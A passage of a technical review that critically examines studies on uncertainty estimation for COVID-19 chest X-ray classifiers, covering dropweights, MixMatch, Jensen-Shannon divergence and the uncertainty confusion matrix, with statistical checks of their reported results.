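The uncertainty came from dropweights, a variant of dropout that Ghoshal, Tucker and colleagues (2020) describe in full in *Estimating uncertainty in deep learning for reporting confidence to clinicians*. Dropout switches off a unit and all its connections, while dropweights sets individual connections to zero and may also remove whole units. In a layer that joins 100 units to 4 outputs, dropout on the 100 units can produce $2^{100}$ different networks, while removing any of the 400 connections can produce $2^{400}$. Ghoshal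 and colleagues follow Gal's proof for dropout to argue that training with dropweights also approximates a Bayesian posterior. As in MC dropout, the random removal stays on during prediction.

For COVID-19, Ghoshal and Tucker tried removal rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with 10, 25 and 50 runs per image. They applied dropweights only in the fully connected part of the network. The convolutional layers stayed fixed, so every run on an image used the same features. If those layers don't detect a faint patch in the lung, the patch can't make the predictions differ between runs. Leibig and colleagues had put dropout after every convolutional layer in their retinal study.

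It is not clear that dropweights works better than dropout. Ghoshal and colleagues compared the two in classification tests on brain MRI scans. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and true labels, was 0.65 for dropweights and 0.70 for dropout. Negative log predictive density, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, was 124 for dropweights and 1,313 for dropout. Lower is better on both measures. But when they used ensembles, the negative log predictive density was 3.6 for dropout and 44 for dropweights. They nevertheless concluded that the dropweights ensemble brought a significant improvement.

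The same article corrects a bias in the entropy scores. With few runs, predictive entropy comes out too low on average. Take an image that gets a COVID-19 probability of 0.95 in half of all possible runs and 0.05 in the other half, so that its predictive entropy over many runs is 0.69. Two runs will agree half the time, and their entropy is then only 0.20, so the average estimate from two runs is 0.45. The correction, called the jackknife, recomputes the entropy with each run left out in turn. With $\hat H$ for the entropy from all $T$ runs and $\hat H_{-t}$ for the entropy without run $t$, the corrected value is

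$$\hat H_{\text{jack}} = T \hat H - \frac{T-1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat H_{-t}$$

With the correction, two runs that agree still give 0.20, and two that disagree give $2 \times 0.69 - 0.20 = 1.19$. The average is then 0.69, the correct value, although 1.19 is above the maximum entropy for two classes. With 25 runs, the uncorrected estimate for this image is only about 0.02 too low, so the correction makes little difference at the numbers of runs used for COVID-19.

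### What the study reported

Ghoshal and Tucker found higher uncertainty on wrong predictions than on correct ones at every removal rate and number of runs. As examples, they show a correctly classified image with an entropy of 0.009 and a misclassified one with an entropy of 0.55. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between each uncertainty score and the prediction error:

| Dropweights rate | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
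|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9952 | 0.8980 |
| 0.3 | 0.9968 | 0.8873 |
| 0.5 | 0.9951 | 0.8754 |

They concluded that predictive entropy is the better measure of uncertainty.

Ghoshal and Tucker do not make clear what they mean by "error". They first describe it as the difference between estimated and actual values, but then write that they measured it with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Their formula comes from work on networks that generate images, where it compares real data with generated data. A diagnostic network generates no images, and they do not specify which two distributions they compared. They also do not state whether each point in the correlation is one image or a group of images.

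### The highest correlation with right and wrong

In the simplest sense, an error is a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a network misclassifies two of ten images, and a perfect uncertainty score ranks those two highest. Spearman's correlation between the score and the errors is still only 0.70, because the score gives each image a different rank while the outcome has only two values.

The general limit follows from the definition of Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks:

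1. Rank a large number of images by uncertainty and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. If no two images tie, the rescaled rank $U$ has a mean of $1/2$ and a variance of $1/12$.
2. Let $B$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. With error rate $e$, its mean is $e$ and its variance is $e(1-e)$. Replacing the two values of $B$ by ranks only rescales them, which leaves the correlation unchanged.
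3. The covariance is largest when the wrong predictions fill the top share $e$ of the ranking. Their average rank is then $1 - e/2$, so the covariance is $e(1 - e/2) - e/2 = e(1-e)/2$.
4. Divide the covariance by the two standard deviations:

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{e(1-e)/2}{\sqrt{1/12}\,\sqrt{e(1-e)}} = \sqrt{3e(1-e)}$$

An imperfect score reaches a fraction $2A - 1$ of this maximum, where $A$ is the error-detection AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one.

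| Error rate | Highest possible correlation | Correlation if the AUROC is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The limit on this correlation is highest, at 0.87, when half of all predictions are wrong. A correlation of 0.995 between entropy and wrong diagnoses on single images is therefore impossible, so Ghoshal and Tucker must have correlated entropy with something else.

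### If error means missing probability

One candidate comes from the Wasserstein distance. If any two different diagnoses are one unit apart, the distance between a prediction and the true label is one minus the probability of the true class. For example, if a network gives a COVID-19 patient a probability of 0.9 for COVID-19, matching the true label requires moving the remaining 0.1 by one unit, so the distance is 0.1.

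Under this definition, error and entropy are almost the same quantity for any image that the network classifies correctly. With two classes they give exactly the same order: as the probability of the correct class falls from 1 to 0.5, the error and the entropy both rise steadily, so Spearman's correlation among the correct predictions is exactly 1. With four classes the entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but it cannot vary much:

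| Probability of the true class | Error | Entropy if the rest is on one class | Entropy if the rest is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Every image in one row has a higher entropy than any image in the row above, whatever the network has learned about lungs.

Wrong predictions can lower the correlation, since a confident mistake has a large error and a small entropy. How much they lower it can be worked out for two classes. Assume the worst case for a referral system, an uncertainty score with the same distribution on wrong and correct predictions. Spearman's correlation equals $1 - 6\,\mathbb{E}[D^2]$, where $D$ is the difference between an image's two rescaled ranks. A correct prediction at uncertainty rank $U$ has the error rank $(1-e)U$. A wrong one has the error rank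 $1 - eU$, because the wrong predictions all have larger errors than the correct ones and the most confident of them has the largest. Averaging over both groups gives $\mathbb{E}[D^2] = e/3$, and so

$$\rho = 1 - 2e$$

A score that is useless for finding mistakes would still have a correlation of 0.80 with 10% errors and 0.98 with 1% errors. A score that ranked every mistake above every correct prediction would reach $1 - 2e^3$, where $e$ is the error rate, or 0.998 with 10% errors. The range from useless to perfect is very narrow, so it is impossible to tell where 0.995 falls within it without knowing the error rate.

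This definition of error would also explain why mutual information correlated less strongly with error (0.88) than predictive entropy did (0.99). Mutual information depends on how much the runs disagree, while the error and predictive entropy are both calculated from the same averaged probabilities. The gap would then be no reason to prefer entropy for finding mistakes. In the large retinal test that counted missed disease after referral, mutual information did better than entropy.

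Grouping could also explain the correlation of 0.99. If the study sorted the images into groups by uncertainty and correlated each group's average uncertainty with its average error, a value near 1 is easy to get. For example, if average uncertainty rises in equal steps across ten groups while the error rate rises in equal steps from 2% to 11%, the correlation is exactly 1, even though 89% of the predictions in the most uncertain group are correct.

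Ghoshal and Tucker cite *Quantifying the uncertainty of deep learning-based computer-aided diagnosis for patient safety* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2019) for this way of judging uncertainty. Laves and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on 84,484 cross-sectional scans of the retina, and their abstract reports the same correlation of 0.99 between uncertainty and prediction error. Two years later, in *Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), Laves found that uncertainty from variational Bayesian inference, the family of methods that includes MC dropout, "is miscalibrated and does not represent the predictive error well". The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because an uncertainty score can rank errors well even when its values are too high or too low. But the later finding makes it hard to treat the 0.99 as proof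 that uncertainty follows error closely.

### The simulated referral

The referral experiment is closer to what a hospital needs. Ghoshal and Tucker ranked the test images by predictive entropy and drew a referral curve. Accuracy on the remaining images rose as they referred more, and it was higher than when they removed images at random.

They then compared the network with two kinds of hypothetical radiologist, a beginner assumed to be right 60% of the time and an experienced reader assumed to be right 80% of the time. They concluded that with a beginner, relying on the network alone gives a more accurate diagnosis. With an experienced reader, the combined performance reached almost 90% when the network rejected almost 40% of the images.

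It is unclear whether the 90% is the accuracy of the network and reader together or of the network alone on the images it kept. In the first case, the network must have been right on about 97% of the images it kept, because $0.6 \times 0.967 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.90$. But Ghoshal and Tucker also write that only the images kept by the network count towards the accuracy. The whole system would then be right on 86% of images ($0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.8$), or 78% with a beginner.

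Both calculations assume that the radiologist is as accurate on the referred images as on any others. If the experienced reader were right on only 60% of the referred images, the more favourable figure of 90% would fall to 82%.

Ghoshal and Tucker add that uncertainty-based referral can be distinguished from random referral after referring fewer than 2% of decisions, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. Two percent of the test set is about 24 images. If the network's accuracy were 80% and all 24 were mistakes, removing them would raise it to 81.6%, while the sampling error on about 1,200 images is 2.3 points in either direction. The intervals therefore probably reflect only the random choice of images to remove, and not how much the result would vary with a different set of patients.

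### Costs and calibration

The authors returned to the same 5,941 images to deal with the unequal costs of different mistakes. In 2020 they had handled these with class weights. Ghoshal and Tucker (2022), in *On Calibrated Model Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, built the costs into the Bayesian approximation. They started from a table of utilities $u(y, h)$, which gives the value of choosing diagnosis $h$ when the truth is $y$. Standard decision theory would first approximate the posterior and then choose the diagnosis with the highest expected utility. Their method, which earlier researchers had developed for dropout, adds the utility to the training objective:

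$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VI}} + \mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\log \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, w)\, u(y, h)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VI}}$ is the usual variational inference objective and $q$ is the approximate distribution over weights. Any approximation has errors, and the extra term pushes $q$ to be more accurate where the choice of diagnosis matters.

The study's utilities hardly reflect its intended priority. A correct diagnosis has a utility of 2.1, while calling a COVID-19 patient normal and calling a healthy person a COVID-19 patient both have a utility of 1.2. A missed infection and a false alarm therefore count as equally bad, although the method was motivated by the difference between them. The utility depends on the direction of the mistake only when the network confuses bacterial or viral pneumonia with COVID-19 or with normal lungs, and then it is 1.2 in one direction and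 1.4 in the other.

They compared an ordinary Bayesian network, one with a weighted loss and the cost-aware one, each with a dropweights rate of 0.3 and 25 runs:

| | Ordinary | Weighted loss | Cost-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70.12 | 74.09 | 80.88 |
| Expected calibration error | 13.27 | 4.71 | 7.01 |
| Uncertainty calibration error | 16.05 | 28.79 | 10.86 |
| Maximum uncertainty calibration error | 3.77 | 5.42 | 1.91 |

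Accuracy improved by almost 11 points, but the calibration results are harder to interpret. The weighted network had the best expected calibration error. Uncertainty calibration error sorts images into bins by uncertainty and averages the gaps between each bin's uncertainty and its error rate, so a lower value should be better, which would favor the cost-aware network. But Ghoshal and Tucker write that a higher value indicates better calibration, which would favor the weighted network. The bottom row should hold the largest gap in any bin, but it has values below the average gaps in the row above, so at least one of the two rows must be on another scale or follow another definition.

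The measure has another problem, whichever direction is chosen. It compares uncertainty with error rate, which are different quantities. When a perfectly calibrated four-class network is 90% confident, it is wrong 10% of the time, but its entropy is between 23% and 31% of the maximum. Such a network would therefore have a large uncertainty calibration error.

Ghoshal's doctoral thesis, *When the Machine Does Not Know* (2022), reports the same experiment with additional measures. Some use bins that adapt to where the predictions lie instead of equal-width bins, and here too the thesis marks a higher uncertainty calibration error as better. The cost-aware network has the highest value, 0.54 against 0.33 for the other two. If the measure is an error, as its formula implies, this network was the worst of the three.

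The thesis also contains a more useful result, the area under the risk-coverage curve. This is a referral curve with the error rate in place of accuracy. The area is the average error rate over all shares of images kept, and a smaller area is better. If the images were in random order, the area would equal the network's overall error rate $e$. If all the mistakes came first for referral, it would be $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$. These two limits show how much of the possible benefit the ranking achieved:

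| | Ordinary | Weighted loss | Cost-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with random order | 0.296 | 0.265 | 0.190 |
| Area that Ghoshal reports | 0.173 | 0.140 | 0.082 |
| Area with perfect order | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| Share of the possible gain | 50% | 55% | 63% |

The ranking was clearly useful but far from the near-perfect order that a correlation of 0.99 suggests. On a separate set of COVID-19 CT scans, the same calculation gives 41% for the ordinary network and 68% for the cost-aware one.

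All these areas are for the four diagnoses combined, and pneumonia and normal images make up nearly the whole test set. For COVID-19, Ghoshal and Tucker report that the ordinary network often labelled infected patients as normal and that the cost-aware network avoided this. The test set has about 14 infected patients, so each one changes the sensitivity by about 7 percentage points.

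## Training with few labelled X-rays

Ghoshal and Tucker had only 68 images of COVID-19. Hospitals can produce X-rays quickly, but someone must confirm the diagnosis before a network can learn from an image in the ordinary way. Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and colleagues tested whether adding images without a diagnosis improves a network's uncertainty estimates in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation With Semi-supervised Deep Learning for COVID-19 Detection* (2021). With the fewest labels, their measure of how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones rose by 81 to 142%. However, the improved network made only about two mistakes per test set, so the measure is based on very little data.

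### The images and the training runs

The dataset consisted of 99 frontal radiographs of COVID-19 patients from the GitHub collection that Ghoshal and Tucker had used, and 99 normal radiographs from the same Kaggle collection. Each random split put 138 of the 198 images in the training set and the other 60 in the test set. The image classifier was a WideResNet pretrained on everyday photographs.

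One version of the network trained only on labelled images, using 20, 30, 60, 70 or 100 from the training set. The other also trained on the remaining 118 to 38 images without labels. The results are averages over ten random splits. These splits are not independent, because the 600 test predictions for each setting come from the same 198 images.

### How MixMatch uses images without labels

The training method, MixMatch, comes from Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019). The network produces provisional labels for the unlabelled images and then trains on them:

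1. Alter each labelled image slightly at random, for example by flipping or cropping it.
2. Make two altered copies of each unlabelled image, run both through the current network and average the two sets of class probabilities.
3. Sharpen the average, which means pushing it towards 0 and 1, and use the result as the provisional label.
4. Blend each image with a randomly chosen partner from the whole batch, and blend their labels in the same proportion. The original image always has at least half the weight.
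5. Update the network with a loss that has one part for the labelled images and another for the unlabelled ones. The weight of the second part grows during training.

Sharpening raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\tilde{p}_c = \frac{p_c^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

Berthelot and colleagues used $T = 0.5$ in all their experiments, which turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.84. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues used 0.25, which they describe as the recommended value, and this turns 0.7 into 0.97. MixMatch therefore trains the network to be confident about unlabelled images. That could make its probabilities less trustworthy, so the effect on its uncertainty estimates is worth testing.

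With 250 labels, MixMatch cut the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 38% to 11%. Unlabelled images far outnumbered labelled ones in that test, whereas the COVID-19 study had at most six unlabelled images for each labelled one.

### Three uncertainty scores

The simplest of the three scores was the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had established as the baseline for finding a network's mistakes. Their CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%, but a randomly chosen correct answer still had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time.

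MC dropout supplied the second score, the standard deviation of the output over 100 runs.

The third, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), needs only one run. It represents each class by a centre in the network's feature space, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. An image far from every centre counts as uncertain. In the original version, which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, an image with features $f(x)$ gets this score for class $c$:

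$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $e_c$ is the class centre, $n$ is its length, $W_c$ is a matrix the network learns for that class and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The score is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores can all be low, which means none of the known classes fits.

Training has to pull images towards the right centre while keeping the network sensitive to changes in the image. Without that sensitivity, the network may give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prevent this with a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that keeps the output from changing too little or too much when the image changes.

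The COVID-19 study left out most of this because it used methods that work on an already trained network. It replaced $W_c$ with 1 and measured plain distances to the class centres. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists DUQ among the methods that need changes to the model, so DUQ does not really fit the study's requirement. The study therefore tested a simplified distance score, and its results provide little evidence about DUQ as originally designed.

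### Comparing the scores of right and wrong answers

Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues rejected the expected calibration error (ECE) because it requires scores between 0 and 1, while the MC dropout spread and the distances are on other scales. They also criticised it for averaging each bin and ignoring variation within it. They objected to referral curves because a more accurate network starts from a higher point, which makes the curves of networks with different accuracy hard to compare. They thought the uncertainty confusion matrix, a table of certain and uncertain predictions that another group had proposed, had no statistical meaning by itself.

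Instead, they made one histogram of the scores for correct predictions, $p$, and one for wrong predictions, $q$, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b p_b \log_2\frac{p_b}{m_b} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_b q_b \log_2\frac{q_b}{m_b}, \qquad m_b = \frac{p_b + q_b}{2}$$

It is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains it as the amount that a single draw tells you about which of two distributions it came from. Suppose the scores fall into three bins:

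| Uncertainty | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Average $m_b$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.143 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.143 |

The divergence is 0.29. It measures only how different the histograms are, so it would also be 0.29 if the two columns were swapped, so that most mistakes had low uncertainty and referral did more harm than good. A separate check is needed to show that wrong answers have higher uncertainty. In this study, they had higher uncertainty on average for every score and number of labels.

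The error-detection AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used in 2016, would have avoided this problem. It works on any scale, needs no bins, falls below 0.5 when the ranking is the wrong way round, and has a standard significance test. The COVID-19 study describes its own measure as statistically relevant but reports no significance test.

### Results

The first number in each table cell is for training on labelled images only, and the second is for MixMatch. The last three columns give the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

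| Labels | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers per 60 | Softmax | MC dropout | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.6 → 96.5 | 11.0 → 2.1 | 0.24 → 0.58 | 0.27 → 0.49 | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| 30 | 89.0 → 97.6 | 6.6 → 1.4 | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 0.14 → 0.11 |
| 60 | 96.0 → 97.1 | 2.4 → 1.7 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| 70 | 95.8 → 96.8 | 2.5 → 1.9 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.14 |
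| 100 | 97.5 → 90.0 | 1.5 → 6.0 | 0.51 → 0.29 | 0.55 → 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.09 |

With 20 labels, adding unlabelled images through MixMatch raised the divergence by 142% for softmax, 136% for the distance score and 81% for MC dropout. With 60 or 70 labels, the gains for softmax and MC dropout were only 8 to 18%. With 100 labels, MixMatch made all three scores worse by about 40%, and accuracy also fell. The study does not explain this drop, though only 38 unlabelled images were left at that point.

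The improvement came from the unlabelled images making the network more confident when it was right, not more hesitant when it was wrong. With 20 labels, MixMatch raised the average softmax probability of correct answers from 0.82 to 0.95, while that of wrong answers stayed at about 0.74. The average MC dropout spread fell from 0.54 to 0.31 on correct answers and hardly changed on wrong ones.

Softmax and MC dropout performed about equally well. In their abstract, Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues credit MC dropout with the best results, but in their conclusion they call the comparison "rather mixed". Given similar performance, softmax is the better choice because it needs only one run, whereas MC dropout needed 100.

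Later work gives some support to the simpler score. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested whether predictions stayed the same after six mild changes to the image, such as blurring, in 201 evaluations that included medical images. On unaltered test data, this check was worse at finding mistakes than the highest softmax probability in every family of models. But softmax doesn't always do well on chest X-rays. *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports that confidence scores detected failures poorly on ChestX-ray14, a large public collection, and that MC dropout got worse as the definition of failure became stricter.

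The distance score performed worst throughout. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues suggest this is because images of the two classes look so alike that their centres lie close together. The missing training is another likely reason. When van Amersfoort and colleagues left out the gradient penalty in a small two-dimensional example, the uncertainty estimates were much worse. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ, the full method, failed to reach reasonable quality on larger image sets until the penalty was replaced with another technique.

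### Two wrong answers in a histogram

With 20 labels and MixMatch, the histogram of wrong answers contains about two predictions per split. The exact number is uncertain because the study's F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, are inconsistent with its accuracies on a balanced test set. If the F1 scores are right, there were about four wrong answers with MixMatch and 15 without it.

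Such small samples push the divergence up. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) shows that two samples from the same distribution have a positive expected divergence, which shrinks as the samples grow. For example, suppose an uncertainty score is useless and the correct answers are spread evenly over ten bins. Two wrong answers give a divergence of 0.61 if they land in different bins and 0.76 if they land in the same bin, for an average of 0.62. With eleven wrong answers, the average is 0.21. The useless score would therefore seem to triple in quality if the network's errors fell from eleven to two.

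The reported rise for softmax, from 0.24 to 0.58, is about this size. The comparison is rough because the study does not give its number of bins, and the effect is smaller if most correct answers share a few bins. The effect would be much smaller if the histograms pooled all ten splits, with divergences of about 0.02 and 0.10 for the useless score. The scale is also ambiguous because the study uses both "divergence" and "distance" for its measure, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence.

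The reported means and standard deviations allow a check that doesn't depend on histograms. If the scores of correct and wrong answers each followed a normal distribution, the error-detection AUROC would be

$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{|\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}|}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{correct}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a crude approximation, since softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, but it gives an idea of the size of the gain:

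| | 20 labels | 20 labels with MixMatch | 60 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| MC dropout | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Distance | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The improvement with 20 labels was probably real for softmax and MC dropout. It was probably not real for the distance score, because the estimated AUROC stayed slightly above chance while the divergence rose by 136%.

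### Better uncertainty or just better accuracy?

For softmax and MC dropout, the divergence rose where MixMatch improved accuracy and fell where MixMatch reduced it, and Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues observe that the uncertainty estimates improve as accuracy does. For the distance score, however, the divergence fell with 30 and 70 labels although accuracy rose. Comparing networks with similar accuracy helps show whether unlabelled images have any further effect. The network trained with 20 labels and MixMatch was right 96.5% of the time, and the one trained with 60 labels and no MixMatch 96.0%. Their divergences were 0.58 and 0.51 for softmax, and both were 0.49 for MC dropout.

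The estimated AUROCs favour MixMatch slightly more, by 0.03 for softmax and 0.08 for MC dropout. But with all ten splits combined, each figure is based on about 20 to 25 wrong answers and has a standard error of about 0.05. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that unlabelled images improve uncertainty beyond what the gain in accuracy brings. The accuracy gain is useful because a hospital could label 20 images instead of 60. But it may not carry over to practice, since the unlabelled images came from the same balanced set as the labelled ones. The researchers chose this setup to avoid a mismatch between the two, but a hospital's own unlabelled images would rarely be half COVID-19.

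### Two sources of images

Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues warn that their COVID-19 and normal images came from completely different sources, and that differences in the patients' age and ethnicity bias the comparison. They call for validation on better data. They report that the normal images measured 1300 × 600 pixels, while the COVID-19 images ranged from 400 × 400 to 2500 × 2500. The study resized everything to 150 × 150, which would squeeze the normal images to less than half their original width relative to their height, while any square COVID-19 images would keep their proportions.

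A network could use such differences as a shortcut. An accuracy of 96.5% after 20 labelled examples is suspiciously high, since human readers of chest X-rays detect COVID-19 with a sensitivity of about 73%, according to Cochrane. MixMatch would also help a network learn the shortcut, because unlabelled images differ by source too. The uncertainty scores would then reflect how sure the network is about which collection an image came from, and a radiologist who received the uncertain cases would learn little about which diagnoses to doubt.

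## Counting confident mistakes with an uncertainty confusion matrix

A hospital that refers uncertain X-rays to a radiologist needs to know how many of the network's mistakes this would catch and how many correct diagnoses the radiologist would have to recheck. The uncertainty confusion matrix addresses this practical question, though Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues saw no statistical meaning in it. The matrix comes from *Objective evaluation of deep uncertainty predictions for COVID-19 detection* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2022). An earlier version appeared in December 2020.

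The study reports that its best method, an ensemble, gave high uncertainty to 83% of its mistakes. The ensemble made only six mistakes, so 83% is five of them.

### One set of features for every network

Asgharnezhad and colleagues used 522 radiographs from Iran, 391 of patients with COVID-19 and 131 of people without it. They label the second group normal, but note that these people may have had other diseases. A network that always answered "COVID-19" would be right 75% of the time. The study used 75% of the images for training and 25% for testing, which gives 391 training images and 131 test images, coincidentally the same numbers as in the two classes.

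Because they had few images, the researchers pretrained DenseNet121, a 121-layer image classifier, on thousands of chest X-rays from seven older collections with no COVID-19 cases. They compared this network with the same one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Over 100 training runs, the X-ray version was more accurate and more consistent, averaging 93.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

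The p-value for the difference in accuracy was $10^{-39}$, but all the runs used the same 522 images. Adding runs makes a p-value smaller without adding patients. The result rules out luck in training but doesn't show how the comparison would turn out at another hospital.

DenseNet121 converted each image into 50,176 numbers, its features. Small fully connected networks then turned these features into a probability of COVID-19, in one of three ways:

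- **MC dropout** used one network with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 units and a dropout rate of 0.25. The weights leading into the first of these layers alone number about 26 million, for 391 training images.
- **The ensemble** had 30 networks with two or three hidden layers of randomly chosen sizes.
- **The combined method** applied MC dropout to every network in an ensemble of this kind.

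All 30 networks received the same features, so their predictions could differ only because they combined those features differently. The uncertainty score was predictive entropy in all three cases. The study shows two X-rays of people without COVID-19 as examples. MC dropout classified one correctly, with an entropy of 0.17, and the other incorrectly, with an entropy of 0.45.

### The matrix and its four measures

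An uncertainty confusion matrix groups predictions by whether they are correct and whether their uncertainty is above a chosen threshold, whereas an ordinary confusion matrix compares a test's results with the truth.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True certainty (TC) | False uncertainty (FU) |
| Wrong | False certainty (FC) | True uncertainty (TU) |

Asgharnezhad and colleagues call false certainty the worst outcome and false uncertainty a fortunate one, since the prediction is right after all. They define four measures:

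$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TU}{TU + FC} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TC}{TC + FU}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TU}{TU + FU} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TU + TC}{TU + TC + FU + FC}$$

Uncertainty sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions that the threshold flags as uncertain, and uncertainty specificity is the share of correct predictions that it does not flag. Uncertainty precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. Uncertainty accuracy is the share of all predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain.

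The study presents the matrix as new, but cites earlier work that inspired it. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, had already counted the same four outcomes for small patches of street photographs and combined the counts into a score with the same formula as uncertainty accuracy. Asgharnezhad and colleagues applied the counts to whole-image diagnoses and added specificity and precision.

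Every number in the matrix depends on the threshold. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.3 as a good trade-off between the four measures. With natural logarithms, entropy for two classes cannot exceed 0.69, which is lower than some of those thresholds, so they probably used logarithms to base 2, where the maximum is 1. On that scale, a threshold of 0.3 means that a prediction counts as uncertain if the network gives the chosen diagnosis a probability below about 0.95.

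### Five of six mistakes

The study reports ratios but not counts. The test set has 131 images, and for each method only one set of whole-number counts fits the published sensitivity, specificity and precision. The fractions in the table use these reconstructed counts.

| | MC dropout | Combined method | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sensitivity | 0.833 (5/6) | 0.777 (7/9) | 0.833 (5/6) |
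| Uncertainty specificity | 0.704 (88/125) | 0.762 (93/122) | 0.776 (97/125) |
| Uncertainty precision | 0.119 (5/42) | 0.194 (7/36) | 0.151 (5/33) |
| Uncertainty accuracy | 71.2% (93/131) | 76.3% (100/131) | 77.8% (102/131) |

Only the MC dropout accuracy does not match, since 93 of 131 is 71.0%. The close match among the other figures also suggests that the table describes a single run, although the study repeated each experiment 100 times.

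The ensemble flagged 33 of the 131 images. Five of these were mistakes and 28 were correct diagnoses that a radiologist would have rechecked. It did not flag the other 98 images, and it misdiagnosed one of them.

The ensemble's flags caught mistakes better than chance. Flagging 33 images at random would have caught 1.5 of its 6 mistakes on average, and five or more only about 0.4% of the time. The size of that advantage is much less clear. The 95% confidence interval for the share of mistakes caught runs from 36% to 99.6% for the ensemble (5 of 6) and from 40% to 97% for the combined method (7 of 9). The ensemble got 1 of its 98 certain predictions wrong, but the interval for that error rate extends up to 5.6%, which is higher than its error rate on the whole test set (4.6%).

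Asgharnezhad and colleagues conclude that ensembles capture uncertainty more reliably than MC dropout. MC dropout caught as many mistakes as the ensemble but flagged nine more correct predictions as uncertain. The ensemble and the combined method differ in uncertainty accuracy by two images. They say the other measures follow the same pattern, but the combined method has the highest precision and the lowest sensitivity. The basic classifier's accuracy varied by 1.7 points between training runs, or about two test images, so the random seed could explain some of these differences.

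The matrix also counts missed infections and false alarms together as mistakes. Of the six mistakes, the ensemble made one confidently, and it matters a lot whether that one was a missed infection. *Beyond Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which also classifies COVID-19 images, uses a "trust-informed" confusion matrix that separates false negatives from false positives.

The counts also help explain the study's calibration results. The combined method had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 9.85, which must be a percentage because the formula cannot give more than 1. Overconfidence can account for at most 6.9 points of that error, because the method was right on 93.1% of the test images and confidence cannot exceed 100%. If the ECE comes from the same run, at least about 3 points must come from groups of predictions that were right more often than their confidence implied, although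 Asgharnezhad and colleagues write that all their models were overconfident. That would fit the many correct predictions among the flagged images.

### Why uncertainty accuracy favours never being uncertain

The study's summary measure is uncertainty accuracy, which, according to the study, will be high for a reliable model. However, a model can also score high without flagging any of its mistakes. The ensemble flagged five of its six mistakes as uncertain and scored 77.8%. If it had labelled all 131 predictions certain, it would have scored 95.4% (125/131).

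The reason is clear from a comparison with ordinary accuracy, which is $(TC + FU)/N$ for $N$ predictions:

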